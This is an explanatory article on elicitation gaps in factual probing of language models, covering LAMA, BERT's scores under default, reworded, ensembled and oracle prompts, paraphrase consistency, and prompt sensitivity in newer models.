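# Elicitation gaps in factual probing: why tuned and oracle prompts score far higher than standard fill-in-the-blank prompts on the same language model

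## How a fill-in-the-blank test measures what a model knows

Factual probing methods estimate how much factual information a language model has learned from its training text. The usual method is a fill-in-the-blank test. The tester gives the model a sentence with one word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checks whether the model fills in the right word. Researchers at Facebook published the best-known test of this kind, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), in 2019. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, counts 44 datasets for factual probing and describes LAMA as the most prominent of those that cover general knowledge.

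Scores on LAMA depend heavily on the prompt. BERT-large, a language model that Google released in 2018, is the standard example. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, gave it one hand-written sentence for each kind of fact, and it got 32.3% of the facts right. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried many sentences for each kind of fact and counted a fact as known if any of them produced the right word, which raised the score to 56.1%. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, used the single sentence again but added a relevant Wikipedia passage, and the model scored 62.6%. All three tests used the same facts and the same weights, which are the numbers set in training that store what the model has learned.

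BERT is an old model, but newer models still show the gap. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 could reproduce 95–98% of a set of Wikipedia facts when the prompt contained the text that precedes them in the article. When asked ordinary questions with no room to reason first, the same models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts. Later sections discuss these models. The early work that analyzed the gap used BERT, with a test simple enough to explain in full.

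### A model trained on blanks

BERT suits a fill-in-the-blank test because its training consisted largely of filling in blanks. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, randomly picked 15% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in each stretch of text, hid most of them, and adjusted the model's weights so that it assigned high probability to the originals. A model trained this way is called a masked language model. It can use the words on both sides of a blank, whereas a model like GPT works from left to right. Probing researchers call a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___" a cloze prompt, after the cloze task, a test from the 1950s in which people restore missing words to a passage.

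BERT comes in two standard sizes, BERT-base with 110 million weights and BERT-large with 340 million. Both learned from about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. Since the test has the same form as the training, a tester can use the model without further training on questions and answers.

### One fact, step by step

LAMA starts from fact triples. A fact triple consists of a subject, a relation and an object, for example: Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, place of birth, Florence. For the relation "place of birth" Petroni and colleagues wrote one template, "X was born in Y", and used it for every person in the data. This single hand-written cloze prompt is the relation's default prompt. To test the fact about Conti, the tester replaces X with the name and Y with a blank. The model then assigns a probability to every word in a fixed list, and the most probable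 word counts as its answer. If $x$ is the subject, $t_r$ the template for relation $r$, and $V$ the list of words, the answer is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y' \in V} P(y' \mid x, t_r).$$

In LAMA, the model "knows" the fact if $\hat{y}$ is the object in the triple. This rule is lenient in one respect because one correct answer to one sentence is enough. Calderon and colleagues say a model knows a fact only if it reliably answers four questions about it, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object.

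BERT-large's five most probable words for Conti's birthplace are, in order, Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. Rome and Florence both have a log probability that rounds to −1.8, or about 17%, and Naples follows at −1.9. The correct answer is Florence, but the test counts only the top-ranked word, so the model scores zero on this fact, as it would if Florence had ranked 5,000th.

The overall measure is P@1, "precision at one". Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, write it as

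$$\text{P@1} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_r} \mathbb{1}(\hat{y} = y),$$

where $R$ stands for all the relations in the test, $D_r$ holds the facts that belong to relation $r$ (each one a subject $x$ with its object $y$), and the last term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The tester works out the share of right answers within each relation and then averages those shares, so that a relation with 200 facts weighs as much as one with 1,000. P@10 is the same measure with a looser condition: the right word has to be somewhere in the top ten. Conti fails at P@1 and passes at P@10.

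An answer gets credit only if it exactly matches the listed one. Petroni and colleagues print a random sample of BERT-large's answers, and several of the misses are hard to attribute to ignorance. The model ranks "dogs" first when asked what an English bulldog is a subclass of, but the listed answer is "dog". For the political party of Gordon Scholes, an Australian politician, it ranks "Labour" above the listed "Labor". It gives Manila as the origin of *The Sharon Cuneta Show*, but the listed answer is the Philippines.

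Facts with several true answers cause a related difficulty. *KAMEL*, a later, similar dataset, gives the example of Barack Obama, who speaks both English and Indonesian according to Wikidata. If the triple lists English, a model that answers "Indonesian" is marked wrong. The original LAMA paper partly addresses this by removing the other known valid answers from the list before ranking. Jiang and colleagues say they accept only one answer per fact.

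### The T-REx facts and what BERT scored on them

LAMA draws on four sources, but most later work uses only T-REx, the largest collection of encyclopedic facts among them. All three scores at the start are T-REx scores. T-REx pairs triples from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, with Wikipedia passages that state them. T-REx's makers checked this automatic pairing and put its accuracy at 97.8%. Petroni and colleagues took 41 relations and at most 1,000 facts for each, for a total of 34,039 facts. BERT's training text included Wikipedia, so it very likely contained a sentence stating the answer for most of these facts. Absence from the training text is therefore usually a poor explanation for BERT's wrong answers.

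Every object in the test is a single token, which rules out a birthplace like New York. Longer answers would require a method for generating several tokens, and the choice of method would affect the score. The model also ranks only about 21,000 words, the ones common to the vocabularies of all the models in the original comparison. Otherwise, a model with a larger vocabulary would be at a disadvantage because it would have to rank the correct answer above more words.

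With the default prompts, BERT-base scores 31.1 and BERT-large 32.3, while the other models in the 2019 comparison scored between 4.7 and 18.3. Petroni and colleagues also tested a conventional relation-extraction system, which turns sentences into database entries, and gave it the sentences that state the facts. It scored 6.1, or 33.8 with generous help in matching names to entries. By that standard, 32.3 was a strong result for a model that had not been trained to answer questions.

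The model compares less favorably with a much simpler program that ignores the subject and always gives the most common object for each relation in the test. This program scores 22.0 because the answers are so unevenly distributed. Zhong and colleagues report that French is the right answer for 60% of the native-language facts and Antarctica for 72% of the continent facts. The program has to take the most common objects from the test's answer key, so 22.0 is the highest score possible with one fixed answer per relation.

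The comparison differs greatly between types of relation. In the table, "one-to-one" means that each subject has one object and each object has one subject. In a "many-to-one" relation, many subjects share an object, as many people share a birthplace. In a "many-to-many" relation, a subject can also have several objects.

| Relation type | Example | Relations | Facts | Always the commonest object | BERT-base | BERT-large |
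|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | capital of | 2 | 937 | 1.8 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| Many-to-one | place of birth | 23 | 20,006 | 23.9 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Many-to-many | shares border with | 16 | 13,096 | 22.0 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| All | | 41 | 34,039 | 22.0 | 31.1 | 32.3 |

BERT-large gets three in four facts right on capitals, where a fixed answer is nearly useless, but it beats the fixed answer by little more than two points on many-to-many relations. The two capital relations contain under 3% of the facts but have almost 5% of the weight in the average. Without them, BERT-large's average would fall from 32.3 to about 30.1.

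BERT produces the right word for many of the less common objects, so it does more than repeat common answers. Jiang and colleagues also computed a stricter average, which takes the accuracy for each distinct object and then averages over objects, so that getting French right 600 times counts once. Under this average, the fixed answer's score falls from 22.0 to 2.2, while BERT-large's falls only from 32.3 to 25.7.

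When the right word was not ranked first, it was still often near the top. BERT ranked it in the top ten around 60% of the time and in the top hundred about 80% of the time. For more than a quarter of the facts, the listed object was between second and tenth place, where a small shift in probabilities could move it to first. A top-ten place is better evidence of knowledge for some relations than for others. There are only seven continents, so a model that ranks continents above other words will probably have the right one in its top ten even if it hasn't learned the specific fact.

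### Why the score might be a lower bound

Petroni and colleagues knew that the choice of template mattered, because for some relations they had found other wordings that did better and others that did worse. They argued that this makes LAMA a lower bound on what a model knows, and they defended using one template by comparison with an ordinary database. If a database stores employment under the name "works-For", a query for "is-working-for" returns nothing. Measured that way, the database has an accuracy of zero, although it still contains every employment record. Databases don't get such scores in practice because testers always query them by the right name.

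I think the comparison between a language model and a database is weakest on relation names, because a language model, unlike a database, has no schema where the user can look up "works-For".

Nobody can say in advance which wording will work for a given model and relation.

Treating the score as a lower bound on the facts a model has stored requires two assumptions. The first is that correct answers are not guesses. If BERT can produce the right word without having stored the fact, even its score of 32.3 may count facts it does not hold. The second is that a better prompt adds no information about the answer. Otherwise, a researcher who finds a wording that scores 40 cannot conclude that the model already held the extra facts and that the lower bound has risen.

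A sample record on Hugging Face's *LAMA* page shows how the score can understate or overstate what a model knows. The subject is "president of the French Republic", the relation is "applies to jurisdiction", and the object is "France". The template "X is a legal term in Y" turns these into the prompt "president of the French Republic is a legal term in ___". Few people would phrase the question that way, and a model might miss the fact because of it. But the subject contains the word "French", so a model could also answer correctly without knowing anything about the office.

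Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, imagined a quiz contestant who correctly says that the native language of the actor Jean Marais is French, then says that the native language of Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, is Italian. The second answer casts doubt on the first, since the contestant may be guessing from the names. BERT-base gives the same two answers. When Poerner and colleagues deleted the questions in which the name gives too much away, BERT-large's score on T-REx and a smaller LAMA source combined fell from 30.6 to 23.0. The original score therefore cannot separate stored facts from guesses. The fall does not prove that BERT lacked the deleted facts, though, because a model can store Marais's native language and also be able to guess it.

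The 2019 LAMA paper contains a hint of the same problem. BERT-large does better on objects that occur often in its training text, but Petroni and colleagues found no such relationship for subjects. If the model's right answers came mainly from stored facts about the subject, it should also do better on subjects that occur often.

A better prompt can raise a model's score without drawing out more of what the model already knows. Researchers tune a prompt on one set of facts and test it on another. They usually reason that learning Dante was born in Florence, to use Zhong and colleagues' example, should reveal nothing about where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues show that this reasoning fails. Because the answers are lopsided, a prompt that makes "French" more probable for everyone will score higher on native languages whether or not the model holds any more facts about the people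 concerned. An added Wikipedia passage is a clearer case, since its purpose is to supply information.

### The elicitation gap and two meanings of "oracle"

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under a stronger way of asking and its score under the default prompts, with the weights and the facts held fixed. For a way of asking $a$,

$$G(a) = S(a) - S(\text{default}),$$

where $S$ is P@1 or the corresponding share of facts counted as known. For BERT-large the gap is 56.1 − 32.3 = 23.8 points with many prompts and 62.6 − 32.3 = 30.3 points with a relevant passage. The definition is deliberately neutral about causes. A positive gap may come from facts that the default prompt failed to bring out, from luckier guesses, or from information that the new prompt supplied.

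Researchers use the word "oracle" for both of the higher scores, but in different senses. The 56.1 is an any-prompt oracle score, in which a scorer with the answer key gives credit if at least one prompt in the set yields the right word. The prompts include no outside text about the subject. A user without the key would see conflicting answers and have no way to tell which to believe. The 62.6 is a score with oracle context, meaning that the model also receives a passage the tester already knows is relevant to the question. The passage often contains the answer, but the model must still give a single word, which is scored in the ordinary way.

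### Why the baseline changes from paper to paper

Published default scores vary, even for BERT-large. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, report 30.36 on the same 41 relations and do not explain the difference from 32.3. Different word lists are one possible cause. When Zhong and colleagues rescored another group's published prompts, they got 42.2 instead of the reported 42.9 and suspected that the vocabulary was the reason. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, start from 39.08 because they kept only 32 relations. They dropped those in which a subject can have several right answers, which are the ones on which BERT does worst. The 25.7 from Jiang and colleagues is for the same model and prompts but uses their stricter average.

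These differences are large enough to distort a gap. The score of 56.1 and its baseline of 32.3 come from the same paper and use the same facts and averaging method. Subtracting 39.08 instead of 32.3 would give a gap of 17 points rather than 23.8 for the same model.

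## How much the score moves when the same fact is asked in different words

Rewording the prompt is the simplest way to produce an elicitation gap. Cao and colleagues, in the 2022 paper whose BERT-large baseline is 39.08, measured how far the score moves when only the wording changes. They tested BERT-large, RoBERTa-large (BERT's design, trained on more text), GPT2-xl (which processes text from left to right), and BART-large (trained to repair damaged text). For each of 32 relations, they assembled at least five prompts with the same meaning. They took candidates from earlier collections, removed by hand those with a different meaning, and finalized the list before running any experiment. The blank comes last in every prompt because GPT-2 cannot use words that follow it.

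| Model | Worst prompts | Default prompts | Best prompts | Best minus worst | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 23.45 | 39.08 | 46.73 | 23.28 | 8.75 |
| RoBERTa-large | 15.64 | 32.27 | 41.35 | 25.71 | 9.07 |
| GPT2-xl | 11.19 | 24.19 | 33.52 | 22.33 | 8.56 |
| BART-large | 16.21 | 27.68 | 38.93 | 22.72 | 8.35 |

The "worst" and "best" columns use the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring prompt for each relation and then average over relations. BERT-large's score nearly doubles, from 23.45 with the worst prompts to 46.73 with the best. Some of that spread comes from choosing the prompts by their scores on the test facts, and the best prompts would probably do a little worse on new facts. The standard deviation doesn't depend on that choice, and it is still eight or nine points for every model.

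Switching from LAMA's default prompts to the best-scoring wording raises BERT-large's score by only 7.65 points, because the default prompts already put it about two thirds of the way from its worst score to its best. BART-large starts about halfway and gains 11.25 points. The default prompts therefore suit some models better than others, and a comparison that uses one prompt per relation partly measures how well the prompts suit each model.

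As a result, the ranking of the four models depended on the prompt for 31 of the 32 relations (96.88%). A swap between two nearly equal models is enough to count as a change, so this percentage can make the rankings seem less stable than they are, but some of the changes are large. For the relation "owned by", four prompts produced three different best models and three different worst ones.

On more than 70% of the relations, the best and worst prompts are over ten points apart. The most extreme case is "languages spoken", where BERT-large scores 3.90 with one prompt and 65.44 with another, and BART-large goes from 0.22 to 71.94. A tester who used only the lower-scoring prompt would conclude that BART-large contains almost no information about which languages people speak.

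### Different names for the same subject

A tester also has to choose a name for the subject. LAMA uses each entity's default name, but most entities have several names. In tests by Cao and colleagues, BERT-large predicted Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". It predicted Beijing as the capital of "China" but Bangkok as the capital of "Cathay", an old name for China.

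They then collected up to five names for each subject from Wikidata and measured how often a model's answer stayed the same when the name changed. Averaged over relations, this rate was below 40% for all four models.

That is a low number, but it includes several kinds of change. For the capital of the U.S., the model gives the right answer under one name for the country and a wrong one under another, so changing the name loses a correct answer. For Einstein's birthplace, BERT-large predicts Berlin for "Einstein" and Vienna for "Albert Einstein", but he was born in Ulm, so neither answer is correct. For "Isaac Newton" it predicts London, and for "Sir Isaac Newton" it predicts "town", which completes the sentence but isn't a place name. The names also aren't perfectly interchangeable, since "America" can mean two continents and "Cathay" appears mostly in old books.

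### Why some wordings work better

Jiang and colleagues proposed that a prompt works when it resembles the text from which the model learned the fact. If the training data contained "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" many times but "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu" rarely or never, a prompt worded like the second sentence would be a poor way to retrieve the fact.

Their results for individual relations fit this idea. "X is a subclass of Y" is database language, and replacing it with the ordinary "X is a type of Y" raised accuracy by 22.7 points. They saw the largest gains where the default prompt had complicated syntax or unusual wording. But very small edits also had large effects. For athletes' positions, changing "plays in Y position" to "plays at Y position" added 23.2 points. Zhong and colleagues report a score of 0.5 for BERT-base with the default prompt on this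 relation. Some of the gain may come from guessing, since "midfielder" is the right answer to 42% of these questions. For countries of origin, "was made in" beat "was created in" by 10.8 points.

The amount of rewording only weakly predicts how much the results change. Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between the number of edits separating two prompts and how often one succeeds where the other fails.

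One of their examples shows that rewording a prompt can raise the score by making a wrong answer less probable, without making the right answer more probable. DirectX is a set of programming tools made by Microsoft. Given "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranks Intel first with a log probability of −1.06, or about 35%, and Microsoft second at −2.21, or 11%. Given "DirectX is created by ___", it ranks Microsoft first at −2.23, still about 11%, and Intel second at −2.30. P@1 counts only the second result as correct, although Microsoft's probability barely changed.

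The original LAMA paper gives more direct evidence about familiar text. Petroni and colleagues took up to 100 facts per relation, found ten Wikipedia sentences that state each fact, and hid the object in each sentence. The two BERT models and a version of ELMo (an older model) trained partly on Wikipedia ranked the right word near the top and varied least between sentences. Two models trained on a smaller portion of Wikipedia varied more. This fits Jiang and colleagues' explanation, because the steadier models were also the most likely to have been trained on those sentences. The original ELMo fits less well, because it came close to BERT with no Wikipedia in its training text. This suggests that a model doesn't need to have seen the exact sentence in training.

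### Answers in the wrong form

Sometimes a prompt fails because it calls for a different kind of word from the one in the answer key. LAMA's default prompt for citizenship is "X is Y citizen", but its answers are names of countries, so the correct completion is "Jens Evensen is Norway citizen". English grammar calls for an adjective there, so a model trained on English is likely to predict one, and BERT-base fills the blank with "Danish".

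With this prompt, BERT-base scores 0.0 on the relation's 966 facts. Zhong and colleagues report that it scores 41.5 with "X is a citizen of Y". Always naming the most common country in their training data would be right only about 10% of the time, so common answers alone can't explain the higher score. The zero was caused by the default prompt's wording, not a complete lack of knowledge about citizenship. Because LAMA averages over 41 relations, using the default prompt for this one lowers BERT-base's overall score by a full point.

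Better scoring would not make BERT-base right about Evensen. He was Norwegian, so "Danish" is the wrong nationality as well as an adjective where a country name is needed. With the better prompt, the model answers "Sweden", which is a country but still the wrong one. A score of zero caused by bad wording can hide which facts the model knows and which it doesn't.

The English bulldog is a clearer case of the scoring rejecting a correct answer. For the prompt "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT-large gives "dogs" a probability of about 74%, "breeds" 11% and the listed answer, "dog", only 9%. The prompt naturally leads to a plural because a subclass is a class of things.

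Changing the prompt to fix one such answer can break another. For a type of American submarine, BERT-base answers "submarines" with the default "subclass of" prompt and the listed "submarine" with an alternative from Jiang and colleagues' collection. For "edible mushroom", it answers correctly with "mushroom" under the default prompt but gives "category" under the alternative. Over the whole relation, the alternative scores 14.7, compared with 30.7 for the default.

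A prompt's grammar can also make particular answers less likely. The default prompt for occupations is "X is a Y by profession", but one of the most common answers in the data is "actor", which needs "an". BERT-base scores 0.6 on this relation. The article is unlikely to fully explain that score, since plenty of occupations begin with a consonant, but it discourages a frequent correct answer regardless of the model's information about the person.

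### ParaRel and consistency across paraphrases

Answers of the wrong form do not cause all the variation. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) let models choose only among answers of the right kind, and the models still contradicted themselves. For a birthplace, for instance, the model could choose only among the places that appear as birthplaces in the data, which ruled out "Danish" and "town".

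ParaRel was the first large set of paraphrases for measuring the effect of rewording. It contains 328 prompts for 38 of LAMA's relations, with between two and twenty for each. The set starts from the LAMA prompts and adds correct paraphrases from Jiang and colleagues' collection, other phrasings found by searching Wikipedia, and some that the researchers wrote themselves. Graduate students who were shown pairs of sentences agreed that they were paraphrases 95.5% of the time.

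Elazar and colleagues define consistency as agreement between pairs of prompts. Suppose relation $r$ has $n$ prompts, and $\hat{y}_k(x)$ is the model's answer about subject $x$ when the tester uses prompt $k$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of prompts, and consistency is the share of pairs with identical answers, averaged over the facts $D_r$:

$$\text{Consistency}(r) = \frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_r} \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{k<l} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_k(x) = \hat{y}_l(x)\big).$$

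The comparison ignores the correct answer $y$. For Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman born in Amsterdam, BERT-large answers Amsterdam to "X was born in Y", Madagascar to "X is native to Y" and Luxembourg to "X is a Y-born person". None of the three pairs of answers match, so the consistency for this fact is zero. For a Nissan car, it answers Nissan once and Renault twice, so one pair in three matches, on the wrong company. For Yahoo! Messenger, it answers Microsoft all three times, which is perfectly consistent but wrong.

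On the 31 relations that allow only one right answer, BERT-large's consistency was 61.1%. The model got 48.1% of facts right with the original LAMA prompts and 29.5% right with every prompt for the relation. The 48.1% is higher than earlier scores partly because the model had fewer words to choose from. A tester who required a correct answer to every paraphrase would therefore credit BERT-large with about three fifths of the facts it gets right with the original prompts.

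Some of the inconsistency might come from facts the model never learned. To check this, Elazar and colleagues separated the facts that at least one prompt had brought out from those that none had. Consistency was 65.2% for the first group and 48.1% for the second. Even where BERT-large could produce the right answer, about a third of the prompt pairs disagreed.

A second objection is that the paraphrases don't always mean the same thing. "Native to" is used more often with plants and animals than with Dutch politicians, which may explain the answer "Madagascar". Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their prompts "quasi-paraphrases". They also tested pairs that share the same main words and grammatical structure and differ only in word order or tense. BERT-large gave the same answer to both prompts in 78.7% of these pairs. Differences in meaning probably explain some of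 the inconsistency, but plenty remains when the sentences are nearly the same.

A model can also be consistent without knowing the facts. A program that always gives the most common object is 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to be more consistent by penalizing it for giving different probabilities to the same answer under different paraphrases, while still training it to fill in blanks. They used three relations for training and tested on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and accuracy rose from 45.6% to 47.4%. When they trained it with only the penalty, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%.

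### Averaging over wordings

Every model favors different wordings, so a tester comparing two models has to decide which wording to use. Cao and colleagues address this problem with a causal argument. The tester wants to know how much of the score is due to the model, but the habits of English writers also affect the score, because they shape both the text the model learns from and the prompt the tester writes. A model whose training text happens to reflect the tester's habits will score higher, whatever facts it has learned.

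In causal inference, a backdoor path is an indirect link between two variables through a common cause. One such path connects the model and the score through linguistic habit, which affects both. A similar path runs through the names of the subjects, since habit also determines whether writers use "America" or "the U.S." A third runs through the choice of facts. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and LAMA takes its facts from Wikidata, so the test covers topics that were in BERT's training data but may not have been in GPT-2's.

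The standard remedy is backdoor adjustment. The tester scores the model under each combination of prompt and names, then takes an average whose weights are the same for every model:

$$P(E \mid do(M=m), R=r) = \sum_{p} \sum_{x} P(p,x)\, P(E \mid m, r, p, x).$$

$E$ is the performance, $m$ the model, $r$ the relation, $p$ a prompt and $x$ a way of naming the entities in a fact. The expression $do(M=m)$ means that the tester sets the model to $m$ and changes nothing else. $P(E \mid m, r, p, x)$ is the performance with one prompt and one choice of names, and $P(p,x)$ is the weight of that combination. If two models do well with different prompts, the average for each model includes both sets of prompts.

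Nobody can list every possible prompt or say how often people use each one, so Cao and colleagues sample a few prompts and names and assume they are equally likely. To test the adjustment, they ranked eight models 1,000 times, each time on 20 randomly chosen relations. The most common ranking of all eight models came up in 25.5% of the runs with LAMA's default prompts and names, 5.5% with randomly chosen ones, and 68.5% with the adjustment.

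The adjustment makes rankings more repeatable. But averaging reduces random variation whether or not the causal diagram is right, so more repeatable rankings don't confirm the diagram. The equal weights are also hard to defend, since "Cathay" counts as much as "China". Cao and colleagues say they intend only to correct for bias under stated assumptions, not to provide a universally correct test.

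In practice the method also does little about the choice of facts, because it varies the names and prompts but still takes every fact from LAMA. Another of their experiments suggests that this choice matters. They trained models further on 99,000 sentences, varying the proportions drawn from the Wikipedia passages behind LAMA and from general web text. With web text alone, BERT-large fell from 39.08 to 33.08. With the Wikipedia passages alone, it rose to 42.51, while GPT2-medium, a smaller GPT-2, rose from 22.60 to 33.12, which cut BERT-large's lead from 16.5 points to 9.4. This shows that part of BERT's lead came from the text it was trained on, but it is not an elicitation gap, since the weights changed and the passages contain the tested facts.

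An adjusted score estimates how well a model does with a typical wording. It is lower than the score with the best wording and does not estimate how many facts the model has stored.

### How sensitive newer models are

Developers now train models on instructions in many phrasings, and testers ask them whole questions. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), for example, asks Llama-3.1-8B, "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" and then rewords the question in several styles, one of which begins with "Hi" and ends with "if possible?" Both versions make clear that the answer is a country, so the trouble with "X is Y citizen" shouldn't arise.

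Scoring can reintroduce the wrong-form problem, however. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity of newer models to wording comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, questions from six benchmarks in twelve templates each. They then compared the usual automatic scoring with the verdicts of another language model, which judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

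The difference was greatest on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The usual method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, without reading a reply. Under that method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The four open models also kept nearly the same order across templates under the judge, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.30 under the usual method. On MATH, where the automatic scorer could already recognize equivalent expressions, rankings were about equally stable under both methods.

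This is good evidence that a bad scorer can make a model look sensitive to wording, but it is less conclusive about factual recall. The factual benchmark in the set, SimpleQA, consists of short, hard questions and has no rule-based scorer to compare with the judge. Rankings on it were fairly stable under the judge, with a correlation of 0.81. Human annotators checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 SimpleQA questions and reached the same verdict under all twelve templates for 88% of them.

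But a model can be very stable on SimpleQA if it always answers wrongly. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini gets only 15.7% of SimpleQA right. At that rate, it would answer about eight of the 50 questions correctly under any one template. The verdict changed on six of the 50. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different samples, but it suggests that the model gave both right and wrong answers to around half of the questions it ever got right.

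Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves, whereas Hua and colleagues' templates vary only the instructions and the answer format. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases, removed those too close to the original, and used two automatic checks to remove any that had changed the meaning. Human annotators who looked at about 1,250 pairs agreed that the questions meant the same thing in 92–98% of cases. Each of 13 models then answered without random sampling, so that differences between answers came from the wording.

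Average scores barely moved when the questions were reworded. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of SimpleQA right with the original questions and 37.4% on average across all the wordings. Across the models and benchmarks, the change was typically zero to five points, far less than the swings in the BERT-era tests. Individual answers were much less stable, but gains on some questions cancelled losses on others in the averages. Up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results, and for up to 23% of questions the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across the set.

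Some of these changes are between a wrong answer and declining to answer, and neither is evidence that the model knew the fact. On the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-3.5's result on the original wording differed from its most common result for 21.8% of SimpleQA questions. It was correct on 9.1% of the original questions, and its most common result was "correct" for 6.8%, so at most 15.9% of questions could have changed to or from a correct answer. For at least the remaining 5.9%, the model switched between a wrong answer and declining to answer.

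The two papers are compatible if we separate a model's average benchmark score from its answer to a single question. For a newer model with a good scorer, wording has little effect on the average but can still determine whether the model gets a particular question right. Neither paper covers models released since mid-2025, so they don't show how much the problem has shrunk since then.

When a model answers a question correctly and then fails on a paraphrase, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats this as a sign that the model may have the knowledge but cannot produce it reliably. This is reasonable for SimpleQA, where a lucky guess at a name or a date is unlikely. It is weaker for a question with a few likely answers, such as what someone's native language is, because a model that guesses differently each time will sometimes be right.

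## Counting a fact as known if any one of many prompts finds it

No single wording suits every fact, so Jiang and colleagues collected dozens of prompts for each of LAMA's 41 relations and released them as LPAQA, the LM Prompt And Query Archive. They first combined the prompts to give one answer per question without using the answer key, which raised BERT-large's score from 32.3 to 43.9. They then used the key to compute the any-prompt oracle score of 56.1.

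### Collecting the prompts

Most of the prompts come from Wikipedia. Jiang and colleagues took known subject-object pairs for a relation and searched for sentences containing both names, assuming that such sentences often state the relation. They kept the words between the names, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "X was born in Y". This works badly for "The capital of France is Paris", where the only word between the names is "is". So they also used a parser to find the grammatical links between words, and traced the shortest chain of links between the names. They kept everything from the leftmost word on that chain to the rightmost, which gave "capital of X is Y". Adding these parsed prompts raised BERT-base's oracle score from 45.1 to 50.7.

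The LPAQA prompt collection leaves out mined prompts that are longer than ten words or contain only punctuation and very common words, then keeps the 40 most frequent for each relation. Mined prompts are phrased the way people write, but some don't express the relation. For example, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, cite "X to meet Y", which LPAQA lists as a prompt for where a person works.

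Back-translation stays closer to the original meaning. A translation system turns an English prompt $\hat{t}$ into seven German candidates, then turns each German candidate $\bar{t}$ into seven English ones. Jiang and colleagues ranked the 49 results by the probability of the round trip,

$$P(\bar{t} \mid \hat{t}) \cdot P(t \mid \bar{t}),$$

where $t$ is the final English prompt, and again kept the top 40. In this way "X shares a border with Y" can become "X adjoins Y".

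### Getting one answer from many prompts

Jiang and colleagues ranked each relation's prompts by their accuracy on a separate set of training facts from Wikidata. This set had about 949 facts per relation and did not overlap with the test set.

The simplest method uses only the prompt with the highest accuracy. For some relations, the wording of the prompt greatly affects accuracy. For religion, "X who converted to Y" scored 60 points higher than the default "X is affiliated with the Y religion". Even changing one word can matter. Replacing "in" with "at" added 23.2 points for athletes' positions, and replacing "was created in" with "is created in" added 10.0 points for countries of origin.

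A second method averages the log probabilities from the $K$ most accurate prompts:

$$s(y \mid x, r) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log P(y \mid x, t_{r,i}).$$

Here $t_{r,i}$ is the $i$-th most accurate prompt for relation $r$, and the object with the highest $s$ is the answer. Because $s$ averages log probabilities, one prompt that gives an object a very low probability can keep that object from being chosen.

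In the DirectX example, averaging the "developed by" and "created by" prompts gives Intel −1.68 and Microsoft −2.22, so the answer is still wrong. A mined prompt, "___ released the DirectX", ranks Microsoft first at −1.77 and leaves Intel out of the top five, so Intel scores below −3.19. Averaged over all three prompts, Microsoft gets −2.07 and Intel at most −2.18, which makes the answer right. The oracle counts the fact as known with either set of prompts, because one correct prompt is enough.

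The third method gives each prompt its own weight:

$$s(y \mid x, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_{r,i} \log P(y \mid x, t_{r,i}), \qquad w_r = \text{softmax}(\theta_r).$$

$T$ is the number of prompts for the relation, and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to 1. Jiang and colleagues adjusted the numbers $\theta_r$ to maximize the probability of the correct objects in the training facts, keeping BERT's own weights fixed. One prompt usually got most of the weight. For religion, "X who converted to Y" got 0.615, and the next was the odd "Y tirthankara X" with 0.190 (a tirthankara is a great teacher in Jainism).

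### What the answer key adds

The table gives results for the mined prompts together with the default one. The "stricter" rows use accuracy averaged over distinct objects, which Jiang and colleagues call macro-averaged accuracy.

| Model and measure | Default prompt | Best single prompt | Average of top three | Weighted ensemble | Any-prompt oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, P@1 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 35.9 | 39.6 | 52.6 |
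| BERT-large, P@1 | 32.3 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 43.9 | 56.1 |
| BERT-base, stricter | 22.8 | 21.3 | 23.8 | 26.6 | 38.0 |
| BERT-large, stricter | 25.7 | 28.1 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 42.2 |

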